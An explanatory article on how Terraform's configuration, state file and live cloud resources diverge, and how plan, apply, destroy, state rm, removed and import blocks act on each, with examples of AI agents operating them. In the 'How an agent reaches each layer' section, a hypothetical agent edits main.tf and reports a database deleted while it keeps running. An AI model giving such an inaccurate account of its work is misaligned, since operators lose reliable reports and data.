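# Infrastructure-as-code state and live cloud resources when AI agents operate them

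## Configuration, state file and live resource

Infrastructure as code means managing servers, databases, networks and other cloud resources through text files. An engineer lists the resources that should exist and their settings, and a program makes the cloud provider's systems match. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is the most common such program, with 62% of the market according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025). OpenTofu, Pulumi and Amazon's CloudFormation work similarly.

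AI agents, meaning language models that run commands by themselves, have begun to do this work alongside engineers. Both have the same difficulty, which is that the files only describe the cloud, so the files and the cloud can each be changed without the other.

A small example will serve throughout. A shop runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS) with one web server and one database. Its Terraform file, `main.tf`, looks roughly like this, minus the password and network settings:

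```
resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami           = "ami-0abc1234"
  instance_type = "t3.micro"
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  engine            = "postgres"
  instance_class    = "db.t3.micro"
  allocated_storage = 20
}
```

Each block declares one resource. Its type and name form its address, so the server is `aws_instance.web` and the database is `aws_db_instance.orders`. A reader can't tell from the file whether either resource exists.

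### Declaring and commanding

The engineer could have built the shop without any file. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to manage a cloud: a programming library (SDK), a command line, infrastructure as code, and the provider's web console. All four call the provider's programming interface (API), but they differ in what the user has to specify.

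A command such as `aws ec2 run-instances` is imperative. It specifies an action, starting a server, so running it twice starts two servers. A Terraform file is declarative, which means it describes an end state and Terraform works out the actions needed to reach it. Running Terraform twice on the file above still leaves the shop with one web server, because the second run has nothing left to change.

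The benefits of configuration files are mostly those that programmers already get from source code. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* lists versioning, reuse and sharing. With `main.tf` in a version-control system such as Git, a colleague can see who enlarged the database and when, review the next change before anyone makes it, and build a second copy of the shop for testing.

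Making a change through infrastructure-as-code is less direct than calling the cloud API. Adding a label to a server takes one API call, whereas in a large codebase the engineer must first find the module that describes that server. Declaring an end state also hides the steps needed to reach it. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested agents on changing an Azure virtual machine from the "standard" type to the cheaper, interruptible "spot" type. In Terraform this is an edit to a single attribute, but on Azure the provider has to destroy the machine and create another, and Terraform does both without further instruction.

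### The three layers

The configuration (C), the state file (S) and the live resource (L) each hold information about the shop, and any of them can conflict with the others.

C is the configuration, the `.tf` files that people and agents write. Terraform reads C but rarely writes it; the exception is an experimental option that drafts blocks for resources someone wants to import. C is usually kept in a Git repository. It becomes outdated when someone changes the web server outside Terraform. It can also describe a change that hasn't been made yet. If an engineer replaces `t3.micro` with `t3.large` in C, the server remains a `t3.micro` until Terraform applies the change.

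S is the state file, Terraform's own record. It links each resource's address in C to the identifier of the live resource, which C lacks. For example, AWS does not recognize the name `aws_instance.web` and gives the server its own identifier, such as `i-abcd1234`, the example in HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*. S stores the pair, and this link is called a binding. Early Terraform prototypes had no state file and used tags on the cloud resources instead, but not all resources or providers support tags. S also keeps a copy of each resource's attributes as Terraform last read them, and a record of which resources depend on which. Terraform needs the dependency record when someone deletes a block from C, because it can then no longer work out the order of deletion from C.

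By default, Terraform writes its state to a file named `terraform.tfstate` in the working directory and keeps the previous version in `terraform.tfstate.backup`. For teams, HashiCorp's *State* recommends remote storage, so that everyone works from one copy and a lock stops two runs from writing state at the same time. The file is plain JSON, so a person or an agent can open it in a text editor, but HashiCorp warns against editing it directly and provides `terraform state` commands instead.

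Losing S does not harm the shop in the short run, because the server and the database keep running. But Terraform no longer has the bindings, so it treats the two blocks in C as requests for new resources and proposes to create both again on the next run.

The state file can also simply be out of date. Before planning, Terraform normally queries the provider about every resource in the file, a step called the refresh. HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift* notes that this refresh happens in memory, so a plan on its own does not update the saved file. An agent that opens `terraform.tfstate` to check the web server's size therefore gets the size at the last save. Large users often turn off the refresh with `-refresh=false`, because each query takes hundreds of milliseconds and providers limit how many a customer may send. Terraform then plans from the cached values alone, and HashiCorp's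 manual warns that the plan may be incomplete or wrong.

L stands for the live resources, which are the running server and the disk that holds the orders. Anyone with credentials can change L, with or without Terraform, and so can the provider's own automation, such as a service that adds servers when load rises. Someone's reading of L can go out of date, but L itself can't because it is not a record.

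The cloud has no single list of L, so a complete reading is hard to get. Yang and colleagues, in the reconciliation paper, describe the provider's side as fragmented. Each resource exposes its own state through its own API, and a caller has to know that a machine exists before asking about it. That last point is slightly too strong, since providers do offer listing commands, such as `az vm list` on Azure. But a listing command covers one kind of resource and, on AWS, usually one region, so a list of servers in Ohio omits the databases there and the servers in Frankfurt. A query in the wrong region returns an empty list and no error message, which is easy to misread as "there are no servers".

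Products such as Firefly and env0 build an inventory of live resources by repeatedly scanning regions and resource types, which requires constant API calls and introduces some delay. AWS CloudTrail and similar audit logs record changes regardless of which tool made them, but someone still has to work out from the recorded calls what exists today. Terraform's refresh covers only resources already listed in the state file. If a colleague creates a second database in the web console, no plan will propose changing or deleting it until someone imports it.

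The phrase "source of truth" causes some confusion here because Yang and colleagues apply it to the configuration, as many engineers do, while HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* applies it to the state file. Both uses make sense because they concern different facts. C is the authority on what the team wants, and S is the authority on which live object each Terraform address refers to. Finding out what exists now requires querying L.

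### Plan, apply and the ways the layers part

A plan is the step that computes changes. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the live objects it has on record, compares C with the refreshed S, and proposes actions that would make the live objects match C. It carries none of them out. Apply is the step that does. By default `terraform apply` makes a fresh plan and asks for approval; alternatively it executes a plan that someone saved earlier. An unsaved plan from this morning is only a forecast, and a colleague's change at noon can make it wrong. (The rules by which Terraform chooses between creating, changing and destroying come in the next section.)

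Different actions write to different layers, and the names of the commands are a poor guide to which:

| Action | C | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit `main.tf` | changes | – | – |
| `terraform plan` | – | – | – |
| `terraform apply`, with changes to make | – | changes | changes |
| `terraform apply -refresh-only`, after an outside change | – | changes | – |
| `terraform state rm` | – | changes | – |
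| Resize the server in the console or with an `aws` command | – | – | changes |

The fourth and fifth rows are the easiest to misread. An "apply" in refresh-only mode updates Terraform's record without changing any server. `rm` is the Unix command for deleting files, but `terraform state rm` deletes only a binding. HashiCorp's *Command* explains that the object continues to exist at the provider.

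An out-of-band change is a change to L that bypasses C, like the console resize in the last row. Drawing on interviews with a major cloud provider, Yang and colleagues found that engineers commonly make these changes for emergency fixes during an incident, trial-and-error tuning, and temporary logging while hunting a bug. An unapplied change is an edit to C that has not reached L.

Drift is a difference between the configuration and the live resources it describes. HashiCorp's older guide, *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, compares the real infrastructure with the configuration, while its newer tutorial compares it with the state file. An exercise in the tutorial shows why the older definition is more useful. The reader uses the AWS command line to swap the web server's firewall group, which closes the port for remote login and opens port 8080. This changes the live resource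 but not the configuration or the state file. A refresh-only apply then copies the new group into the state file, so the drift is gone by the newer definition. But the configuration still names the old group, and an ordinary apply would now try to restore it.

### How an agent reaches each layer

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The harness is the software around the model that runs this loop. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, places the harness between what the model writes and what happens outside, and distinguishes it from the environment, which consists of the files, shells and APIs the agent acts on.

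The model writes out a request to use a tool, for instance to run `terraform plan` in a shell. The harness picks the request out of the text, runs the command (or refuses, or asks a person first) and adds the output to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Willison points out in *How coding agents work* that the model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation again each time. An agent's information about the shop therefore comes only from its instructions, the files it has opened and the output of earlier commands. This is one more description of the shop, and it goes out of date like the others. If the agent listed the servers forty commands ago, that list won't include any changes made since.

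An agent reaches C by editing files. It reaches S through Terraform's commands or by opening the state file directly. It can change L by running `terraform apply`, or directly through the provider's command line, library, API or web console. Newer routes use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* describes assistants that query Terraform workspaces and explain plans in ordinary language, and the documentation in HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP Server* gives plan and apply as examples of operations that an MCP tool can expose. AWS (2026) announced in May that agents can call any AWS API through a single tool. An agent connected to both Terraform and AWS can change L through C or bypass C, and the two routes look much alike in the conversation because each appears as a tool call followed by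 text reporting success.

That text is not always reliable. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) altered monitoring tools in a benchmark of cloud faults so that they returned empty output without an error. With one such tool in the set, a standard agent's success rate fell from 22.2% to 11.1% at locating faults and from 50% to 40% at noticing them. The model was a mid-sized open one that did poorly even with working tools, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest current agents would perform. But the difficulty does not depend on the model, because a tool that fails this way returns the same output as a working tool querying an empty region.

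Other parties also change the live resource while an agent is working. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two agents and one virtual machine. The first agent wants to delete the machine, and the second wants to replace it by deleting it and creating a new one. If the second agent deletes the machine first, the first agent's deletion fails because the machine no longer exists. The first agent keeps retrying, and when the replacement appears, the next retry deletes it. The error messages are all accurate, but neither agent can learn from them what the other is trying to do. Terraform would not have prevented this, since a Terraform run covers only the resources in its own state and misses changes that others make while it runs.

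This arrangement leads to two errors, both of which people made long before agents did. The first is to mistake an edit to the configuration for a change to the system. For example, an agent asked to remove the shop's database deletes the `orders` block from `main.tf` and reports that the database is gone, but the database is still running, taking orders and incurring charges. Because the edit remains in the repository, the next engineer who runs apply, perhaps only to resize the web server, gets a plan that also destroys the database.

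The second error is to change the system without updating the description. The agent deletes the database with an `aws` command, and this time the report is true. But C still declares `aws_db_instance.orders`, so at the next run Terraform finds the declared database missing and plans to create a new, empty one.

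## How Terraform decides what to create, change and destroy

Terraform uses fixed rules to decide what to do with each resource. It checks whether the resource appears in the configuration (C) and in the state file (S) and, if S lists it, what the provider returns for the live resource (L). For example, if someone deletes the shop's database by hand but it is still in the configuration, Terraform plans a new, empty one. OpenTofu, which began in 2023 as a copy of Terraform's code, follows nearly the same rules.

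### One run, step by step

Suppose an engineer changes `t3.micro` to `t3.large` in the shop's `main.tf` and runs `terraform apply`. Terraform reads the addresses and settings from the `.tf` files in the working directory, then loads the state file for the selected workspace. Workspaces let one configuration have several state files, for instance one for testing and one for production, each with its own servers. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* notes that plan, apply and destroy act only on the currently selected workspace. The same command in the same directory can therefore affect different servers, depending on which workspace someone selected earlier.

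The next step is the refresh, in which Terraform calls a provider plug-in for each binding in S. A provider plug-in is a program that translates between Terraform and one cloud's API. The AWS plug-in looks up `i-abcd1234` and returns the server's current attributes. If AWS reports that the server doesn't exist, the plug-in should remove the record from the state, and the next plan will create the server again, according to HashiCorp's guidance for plug-in developers. Other errors leave the old record in place, so a network failure doesn't make the server look deleted.

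Wrong credentials are a bigger problem. If the engineer is logged in to a different AWS account, Terraform won't find `i-abcd1234` there, and the refresh will drop the binding. A HashiCorp tutorial includes a refresh that would drop all of the tutorial's resources from the state file. The older `terraform refresh` command would have saved that result without asking for confirmation, but refresh-only mode lets the user review it first.

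Terraform can also skip part of the refresh to save time. The release candidates for version 1.17 add a `-minimal-refresh` option that refreshes only the resources with proposed changes (Releasebot, *Terraform Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). If someone has resized a server in the console but C and S still agree about its size, Terraform proposes no change to that server, so it doesn't query the server and misses the resize.

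Terraform then compares C with the refreshed S, starting with the addresses. HashiCorp's *Planning Behaviors*, a guide for Terraform's developers, gives the default rules. Terraform plans to create a resource when C has a block for it and S has no record, and to delete one when S has a record and C has no block. When an address appears in both, Terraform compares the settings and plans an update if they differ. A block can declare several copies of a resource through its `count` setting, and the rules then apply to each copy. If the engineer lowers `count` from 3 to 2, Terraform deletes the third server even though the block is still there.

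Many settings that C omits don't count as differences. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, Terraform fills these gaps with values that the plug-in computed earlier, such as the server's network address, and passes the combined description back to the plug-in. The plug-in can ignore a difference that has no effect, such as extra spaces in JSON. The plan marks as unknown any values that don't exist yet, such as the identifier of a server that Terraform is about to create.

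Terraform also has to put the actions in order. If a server's block refers to a subnet (a section of a private network), Terraform creates the subnet before the server and deletes them in reverse order. For this reason, it splits a replacement into separate delete and create steps, which often belong at different points in the sequence, according to HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph*. Actions that don't depend on each other run in parallel, up to ten at a time by default, so a mistaken apply may already have affected several resources if someone interrupts it after a few seconds.

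Once the engineer approves the plan, Terraform calls the plug-in for each action. As unknown values become available, Terraform fills them in and has the plug-in plan the change again, and any value that the first plan showed must stay the same. This follows the principle, given in the HashiCorp forum thread *When the API doesn't recognize the object ID during `Update()`*, that an apply should do nothing that the plan didn't record. If a colleague deletes the web server between plan and apply, the resize therefore fails with an error, and Terraform doesn't build a new server until a later plan proposes one. For a planned deletion, the advice in another thread, *How should Read() signal that a resource has vanished from the API*, is to ignore a "not found" error, since the object is already gone.

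Terraform records the results in its state as the actions finish. It doesn't undo completed actions when a later one fails, so a failed apply can leave a change partly made. If creating a resource fails partway, Terraform marks the unfinished object as "tainted" and plans to replace it on the next run.

### The eight combinations

A resource can be present or absent in each of C, S and L, which makes eight combinations. This table applies HashiCorp's rules to a normal run, with the refresh on:

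| In C | In S | In L | How it typically comes about | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Ordinary operation | None if the settings match, otherwise update or replace |
| yes | yes | no | Someone deleted the object by hand | Create, after the refresh drops the old binding |
| yes | no | yes | A lost state file, or an object built by hand | Create, which makes a duplicate or fails on a name conflict |
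| yes | no | no | A new block | Create |
| no | yes | yes | Someone deleted the block | Destroy |
| no | yes | no | Someone deleted both the block and the object | None in the cloud; the refresh drops the binding |
| no | no | yes | An object built by hand that nobody declared | None |
| no | no | no | Nothing was ever there | None |

If the state doesn't link a resource block to a cloud object, the plan for that block depends only on the configuration. The plan is the same whether or not the object already exists, because Terraform doesn't search the cloud for objects that might match the block.

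Turning off the refresh changes the outcome when S has a binding to an object that no longer exists. If someone has deleted the shop's database in the console, Terraform run with `-refresh=false` still finds it in S with the settings specified in C, and reports that there is nothing to do. If the engineer has also edited one of the database's settings in C, Terraform plans an update, which fails when it reaches AWS.

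OpenTofu has an extra way to make a resource absent from C. OpenTofu's *Resource Behavior* describes an `enabled` setting inside the block, and with `enabled = false` OpenTofu handles the block as if it didn't exist. So an engineer or agent who uses this setting to "disable" a resource will destroy the live object at the next apply, even though the block is still in the file.

### Why an identical server doesn't count

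Terraform identifies a live resource only by its binding in S. Suppose the binding for `aws_instance.web` is missing, but the server is still running with the image and size that C declares, and perhaps even a "web" label. Terraform will still plan to create `aws_instance.web`, and applying that plan will start a second server, because AWS allows identical servers.

Other kinds of resource need a unique name. If `main.tf` gave the database a fixed identifier, AWS would reject the second one, since an account can use each database identifier only once per region. HashiCorp's *terraform state rm command* states that after someone removes an object from the state, the next plan proposes a new one, whose creation may fail if its name conflicts with the old one. Failure is better for the shop because it stops the run and shows that a database already exists, whereas Terraform reports a duplicate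 as a success. A few kinds of object can be overwritten, which is worse. For example, when Terraform creates a file in an AWS storage bucket that already has a file of that name, AWS replaces the old file.

Terraform plans to delete a resource when its binding has no matching block, and renaming a block is one way this happens. If an engineer renames `aws_instance.web` to `aws_instance.frontend` and changes nothing else, S still records the old address, which C no longer declares, and C declares a new address that S doesn't record. Terraform therefore plans to delete the running server and create another just like it. To prevent this, the engineer can add a `moved` block to C that gives the old and new addresses. Terraform then transfers the binding to the new address before it compares anything, and the plan has no changes.

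The block may also be missing because the engineer is working from the wrong copy of the files. Suppose a colleague added the `orders` database yesterday, and today the engineer runs apply from a week-old Git branch. The branch has no `orders` block but S has a binding for it, so Terraform plans to destroy the database. Nothing in C or S shows whether someone deleted the block on purpose or the branch never had it, so the engineer has to notice the deletion in the plan.

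Terraform refreshes only the resources listed in S. It can therefore print "No changes", or report a successful `terraform destroy`, while a server that someone built by hand keeps running and costing money. An agent can't cite either message as proof that the account is in order or empty, because Terraform didn't check the whole account.

Terraform expects each live object to be bound to only one address. It can guarantee this for objects it creates, but not for existing objects that people import by attaching them to an address by hand. HashiCorp warns that Terraform may behave unexpectedly if two addresses point to one object. For example, if two blocks point to the same server and someone deletes one block as redundant, Terraform deletes the server even though the other block still refers to it.

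### One configuration, three state files

The same configuration can produce very different plans under different state files, because the bindings determine which live resources a run can reach. Suppose the shop has grown to 12 resources, all running, and none takes a setting from another. The engineer has just enlarged the web server in C, and this is the only unapplied change.

The team also has an older state file from three months ago. Since then, it has added four of the 12 resources and replaced a background server. It has also handed two reporting servers over to another team, which now manages them with its own Terraform configuration. The older file has ten bindings. Seven are still correct, one points to the old background server, which no longer exists, and two point to the reporting servers, which are still running. Counting those two, 14 resources are live.

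| State file | Bindings | To create | To change | To destroy | What `terraform destroy` would delete instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | The shop's 12 resources |
| Empty | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Older | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 7 of the shop's resources and the 2 reporting servers |

With the right file, Terraform resizes the web server and leaves everything else alone.

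With an empty state file, Terraform plans to create all 12 resources again. This can happen when someone runs Terraform on a new laptop without the `terraform.tfstate` from the old one. If no names conflict, the apply leaves 26 live resources, 12 of them duplicates. The customers' orders are still in the original database, but the new state file binds `aws_db_instance.orders` to an empty one. The new file doesn't list the originals, so someone has to tell each original from its copy before deleting anything.

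The older file produces a plan that looks more ordinary but does more damage. Terraform creates the four resources that the file predates. It also creates a background server, because the refresh finds that the old one is gone and can't connect its address with the replacement. It destroys the two reporting servers, which S lists but C doesn't declare. The apply ends with 17 live resources and another team's reports offline. An out-of-date state file can cause deletions in such a run, whereas an empty one can't, because it gives Terraform no identifiers to delete.

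Resources in real configurations usually refer to one another, which can raise the counts. If one of the four newer resources were a subnet, Terraform would plan a duplicate subnet with a new identifier. If a server's configuration referred to that subnet, Terraform would plan to replace the server too, because an existing server can't change subnets.

The last column shows what happens if the engineer runs `terraform destroy` instead of apply. According to HashiCorp's workflow page, Terraform uses the state data to determine which real objects to destroy. The result is the same as deleting every block from C and running apply. Terraform therefore deletes a resource that S lists even if C never mentions it, and keeps a resource that C declares if S has no binding for it. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* is less exact. It describes the command as removing all objects that a Terraform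 configuration manages, which could wrongly suggest that an engineer can check the scope of a destroy by reading `main.tf`.

`terraform destroy` is an alias for `terraform apply -destroy` and, like apply, asks for confirmation unless the user has turned that off. `terraform plan -destroy` shows the deletions without making them. But `terraform destroy` doesn't accept a saved plan, so it computes a new one each time, and S may have changed since the preview. The engineer can save the preview with `-out` and pass that file to `terraform apply` to carry out exactly the deletions that a colleague reviewed. The `-target` option limits a destroy to one address and the resources connected to it by dependencies.

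### Updating in place or replacing

When an address is in C, S and L but the settings differ, Terraform can either modify the existing object or delete it and create another. The size of the edit doesn't determine which it does. In the shop's `main.tf`, the web server has two settings, and changing either takes one line. If the engineer changes `instance_type`, AWS can stop the server, resize it and start it again. If the engineer changes `ami`, the disk image that the server starts from, Terraform has to delete the server and build a new one. The new server has a different identifier, and anything stored only on the old server's system disk is normally lost.

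The developers of the provider's plug-in mark the settings that work this way with `RequiresReplace`, or `ForceNew` in the older toolkit. The plug-in documentation on pkg.go.dev describes both. Developers usually mark a setting because the cloud's API has no call for changing it on an existing object. The mark is in the plug-in's code, so the engineer can't see it in C.

Replacing a database can lose its data. Suppose a security review calls for the shop's orders to be encrypted on disk, and an agent adds `storage_encrypted = true` to the `orders` block. AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so the plug-in marks the setting as one that forces replacement. Terraform then plans to delete the database and create an encrypted, empty one. The orders would survive only in whatever backups AWS retains. The safe way is to copy the data into an encrypted database first, but Terraform won't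 do that however the line is edited.

When changing a setting requires replacing a resource, Terraform's plan prints "forces replacement" next to that setting. The summary line is less clear, since Terraform counts a replacement as one creation and one deletion. An old getting-started guide from HashiCorp shows the result for a single replaced server as 1 added, 0 changed and 1 destroyed. An agent that reads only this line can't tell whether a database was replaced or whether one resource was created and an unrelated one deleted.

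When Terraform replaces an object, by default it deletes the old one before it creates the new one, so the service is down in between. The `create_before_destroy` setting reverses the order. Terraform doesn't copy data from the old object to the new one in either case. The setting is off by default because many kinds of object need a unique name, which the old and new objects can't share while both exist. If a server has the setting and depends on a subnet, OpenTofu turns it on for the subnet as well and records that in the state.

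Terraform can also replace a resource whose own settings haven't changed. An engineer can force this with `-replace` when a server has degraded in a way that Terraform can't detect. A `replace_triggered_by` setting makes Terraform replace one resource whenever another changes.

Settings in C can also prevent an update or a deletion. With `ignore_changes`, Terraform ignores differences in particular settings, which is useful when another program is supposed to adjust them. With `prevent_destroy`, it rejects any plan that would delete the resource, including a replacement, so the encryption edit would end in an error. HashiCorp and OpenTofu both document that this protection works only while the setting is in C. If someone deletes the whole `orders` block, `prevent_destroy` is deleted too, and Terraform will then destroy the database. An agent asked to remove the database would most naturally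 make that edit.

Since version 1.12, released in May 2026, OpenTofu has allowed `prevent_destroy` to depend on a variable, so a team can use the same files for its production and test databases but protect only the production one from being destroyed. Terraform users have asked for this since 2016, according to InfoQ (2026), but Terraform still required a fixed value when InfoQ compared the two tools.

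The same OpenTofu release added `destroy = false`, which makes OpenTofu drop the binding and leave the live object running wherever it would otherwise delete it. OpenTofu stores this setting in S, so it still applies after someone deletes the block. When a resource with this setting is replaced, OpenTofu creates the new object and leaves the old one running unmanaged. HashiCorp (2026) added a setting of the same name in Terraform 1.16, released in August, and fixed how it interacts with `create_before_destroy` three weeks later.

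## Removing a resource from Terraform: forgetting it or destroying it

Terraform uses the word "remove" for both destroying a resource and forgetting it. Destroying the shop's `orders` database deletes it at AWS, along with the orders in it. Forgetting the database deletes only its binding in the state file (S), so it keeps running but Terraform stops managing it. Some ways of removing a resource change nothing in the cloud until the next apply.

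In each row of the table, the database starts out in the configuration (C), in S and among the live resources (L). The middle columns show what the action changes immediately, and the last column shows what the next ordinary apply does if nobody edits anything in between.

| Way of removing the database | C | S | L | What the next apply does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the `orders` block from `main.tf` | changes | – | – | Destroys the database |
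| Replace the block with a `removed` block that has `destroy = false` | changes | – | – | Forgets the database, which keeps running |
| Replace the block with a `removed` block that has `destroy = true` or no `destroy` setting | changes | – | – | Destroys the database |
| Run `terraform state rm` and leave the block in `main.tf` | – | changes | – | Creates a second, empty database or fails on a name conflict |
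| Run `terraform state rm` and delete the block | changes | changes | – | Nothing; the database keeps running |
| Run `terraform destroy` | – | changes | changes | Creates everything again, with an empty database |
| Run `terraform destroy` with `-target` on the database | – | changes | changes | Creates an empty database, and anything else that the command destroyed |
| Delete the database in the AWS console | – | – | changes | Creates a new, empty database |

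### Destroying a resource

Deleting the block is the standard way to destroy a single resource, though it looks like the mildest action in the table because it only changes a text file. HashiCorp's *Destroy a resource* gives the steps: delete the block, delete any references to it elsewhere in the configuration, and run apply. Commenting the block out has the same effect.

Leftover references to the database can mislead an agent. If another block uses the database's network address, Terraform stops with an error until someone removes or replaces the reference. An agent that treats this as a coding error will fix the reference, and `terraform validate` will then report that the configuration is valid. But that command checks only whether the files are consistent, and the next plan will still include destroying the database.

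`terraform destroy`, by contrast, deletes the live resources but doesn't edit C, so the next apply builds them again. HashiCorp recommends the command for temporary development environments and notes that people rarely want to destroy long-lived production objects. If a pipeline runs apply after every merge, a database destroyed this way will be back, empty, after the next merge. The same happens after a deletion in the console. In both cases, the engineer also has to delete the resource's block from C to make the removal last.

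The `-target` option limits a destroy to the target and the resources that depend on it, according to an older HashiCorp manual. Targeting a subnet therefore also destroys the servers in it, but targeting a server leaves its subnet in place. HashiCorp's current manual is less clear because it describes the command as destroying a resource "and its dependencies", which could mean that destroying a server also destroys its subnet. In an ordinary apply, `-target` instead includes the resources that the target depends on.

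In HashiCorp's tutorial *Target resources*, the reader has 12 resources and uses a targeted destroy to delete four files in a storage bucket. The plan correctly counts four resources to destroy, but the confirmation prompt reads "Do you really want to destroy all resources?" and warns that there is no undo. The prompt is the same whatever the target, so only the list above it shows what will be destroyed. HashiCorp reserves `-target` for exceptional situations, such as recovering from errors, and Terraform prints a warning saying so each time.

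### Forgetting with `terraform state rm`

The command `terraform state rm aws_db_instance.orders` deletes only the binding, but it prints a message that one resource instance was removed. An agent trying to delete the database might take this message as confirmation, while the database keeps running and AWS keeps charging for it. If the agent then deletes the block as well, the database won't appear in any later plan, and someone will have to find it by querying AWS or reading the bill.

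If the block stays in `main.tf`, the next apply creates a second database, as the previous section explains. The `-dry-run` option doesn't warn about this because it doesn't compute the plan that will follow. According to HashiCorp, it lists the bindings that the command would delete, which helps catch a mistyped address.

One address can also cover many resources. Terraform users often group resources into modules, which are reusable sets of blocks, and `terraform state rm 'module.shop'` makes Terraform forget every resource in the module called `shop`. An index such as `'aws_instance.web[0]'` selects one copy of a resource that has several. If Terraform forgets that copy and `count` stays the same, the next apply creates a new server in its place, and the old one keeps running.

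### Why Terraform added `removed` blocks

Until January 2024, `terraform state rm` was the usual way to forget a resource. Version 1.7, released that month, added the `removed` block, which puts the instruction in the configuration:

```
removed {
  from = aws_db_instance.orders

  lifecycle {
    destroy = false
  }
}
```

The engineer replaces the `orders` block with this one and runs apply. HashiCorp's *Terraform 1.7 adds test mocking and config-driven remove* lists three complaints about the older state commands: they handle one resource at a time, they need direct access to the state and credentials, and they change the state immediately. The first is overstated, since `state rm` accepts a whole module. The other two are more serious. An engineer who runs `state rm` on a laptop needs write access to the production state, and the command leaves no change in Git for a colleague to review.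 It also leaves C and S mismatched until someone edits the file.

A `removed` block lets a colleague review the edit and the plan before anything happens to S. It also replaces the old block in the same edit, so no declaration is left from which Terraform could create a duplicate. HashiCorp lists several reasons to forget a resource, including moving it to another workspace, cleaning up the state after a failed apply, and replacing a provider plug-in. It now recommends the block over `state rm`, which HashiCorp (2024) kept for cases where editing the state directly is appropriate.

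A plan that forgets the database has a line stating that Terraform will no longer manage it but won't destroy it. The summary below reads "0 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", because Terraform doesn't count forgotten resources. A script or agent that reads only the summary will therefore miss that Terraform will stop managing the database. Terraform does print a separate warning that lists the objects it will stop managing. In HashiCorp's *Request for testing*, a forum thread about the feature, a tester proposed a separate count for changes to the state. A Terraform developer liked the distinction but replied that changing the summary would be difficult because of existing integrations.

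The default setting is more dangerous, because Terraform destroys the resource unless `destroy` is set to `false`, in which case it only forgets it. HashiCorp's *removed block reference* explains this, but it opens by describing the block as a way to remove a resource from state without changing the underlying infrastructure. Someone who reads only the opening could write a block that deletes the database they meant to keep.

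Users objected to this design before the release. One argued in the forum thread that a `removed` block should never delete anything, just as an `import` block never creates anything. Ordinary resource blocks would then control the live objects, while `removed` and `import` blocks would control only the state. The developer answered that forgetting a resource is rare, and that an explicit `destroy = false` is clearer to someone who finds the block years later. He also wanted `removed` blocks to do more than forget resources. Deleting a resource block also deletes any special instructions for destroying the resource, such as a script to run beforehand, but a `removed` block can keep them.

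The developer is right that `destroy = false` is hard for readers to misunderstand, but the default matters most to whoever writes the block. A writer who omits the setting loses the database, whereas the opposite default would have left them with an unmanaged database and a larger bill.

A `removed` block also can't target a single instance of a resource. HashiCorp's *Remove a resource from state* rules out addresses with an index, such as `aws_instance.web[1]`, so removing one instance still requires `state rm`. OpenTofu has its own `removed` block, which OpenTofu's *Source Code Origination* (2024) calls "similarly named, but functionally different" from Terraform's. An engineer who moves files between the two tools should check the plan again, because the block may not have the same effect.

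### Reversing a forget with import

To manage a forgotten resource again, an engineer has to import it, which creates a new binding to the existing object. The engineer puts the resource block back in C and adds an `import` block with the resource's address in C and the identifier that the provider uses for it. The plug-in's documentation gives the form of the identifier for each resource type. For a server, it looks like `i-abcd1234`.

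If an engineer reverts the commit that added the `removed` block, the `orders` block returns to C but the binding doesn't return to S, so Terraform would plan to create a new database.

The older `terraform import` command changes the state immediately, as `state rm` does. HashiCorp's *Import* presents the `import` block, added in version 1.5, as the form that people can preview. The preview matters because Terraform imports the object and compares it with C in the same plan. In the forum thread, a tester moved a container image store from one AWS plug-in to another by forgetting it under the old address and importing it under the new one. His plan had one import and one change, although every setting he had written in the new block matched the existing object. The change covered only settings the block left out, whose values would be known only during the apply. If the block had given a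 different value for a setting that forces replacement, Terraform would have planned to destroy the object it was importing. An import plan for a database should therefore show nothing to destroy.

Importing can also lose information because, as the developer in the thread pointed out, the cloud stores an object's own data but not what Terraform had recorded about it. If the database has been destroyed, there is nothing left to import. The engineer would have to restore a backup, if there is one, as a new database and import that.

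### The same choice in CloudFormation and Pulumi

CloudFormation builds a group of resources called a stack from a file called a template. Each resource in the template can have a deletion policy. AWS's *DeletionPolicy attribute* describes the main options: `Delete` destroys the resource, `Retain` leaves it in place but stops managing it, and `Snapshot` saves a copy of its data before destroying it. The policy applies when someone deletes the whole stack or removes the resource from the template and updates the stack.

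`Delete` is the default for most resources, but for a standalone database like `orders` the default is `Snapshot`. Removing the database from a CloudFormation template therefore still destroys it but leaves a copy of its data. AWS warns that retained resources and snapshots continue to cost money. If an edit makes CloudFormation replace a resource, however, it deletes the old one even under `Retain`.

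Pulumi, whose users describe infrastructure in general programming languages such as Python, has a setting called `retainOnDelete`. According to Pulumi's *Resource option*, this setting makes Pulumi drop the resource from its state without asking the provider to delete it. Unlike CloudFormation's `Retain`, it also covers replacements. The engineer has to run `pulumi up` after adding the setting and before deleting the resource from the program, because after that Pulumi can read the setting only from its saved state. To delete the live resource later, the engineer has to use the provider's own tools, or import it again and turn the setting off.

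Pulumi's equivalent of `terraform state rm` is `pulumi state remove`, formerly `pulumi state delete`. It has more safeguards than Terraform's command. According to Pulumi, it won't remove a resource from state if other resources depend on it, and it removes a protected resource only if the user adds `--force`. The new name is part of a wider change. Pulumi's *Better CLI Interactions for Agents and Humans* (May 2026) describes settling on a short list of verbs, including `remove`, so that people and agents can guess the right command. An agent that guesses `pulumi state remove` still has to know that the command leaves the live resource running.

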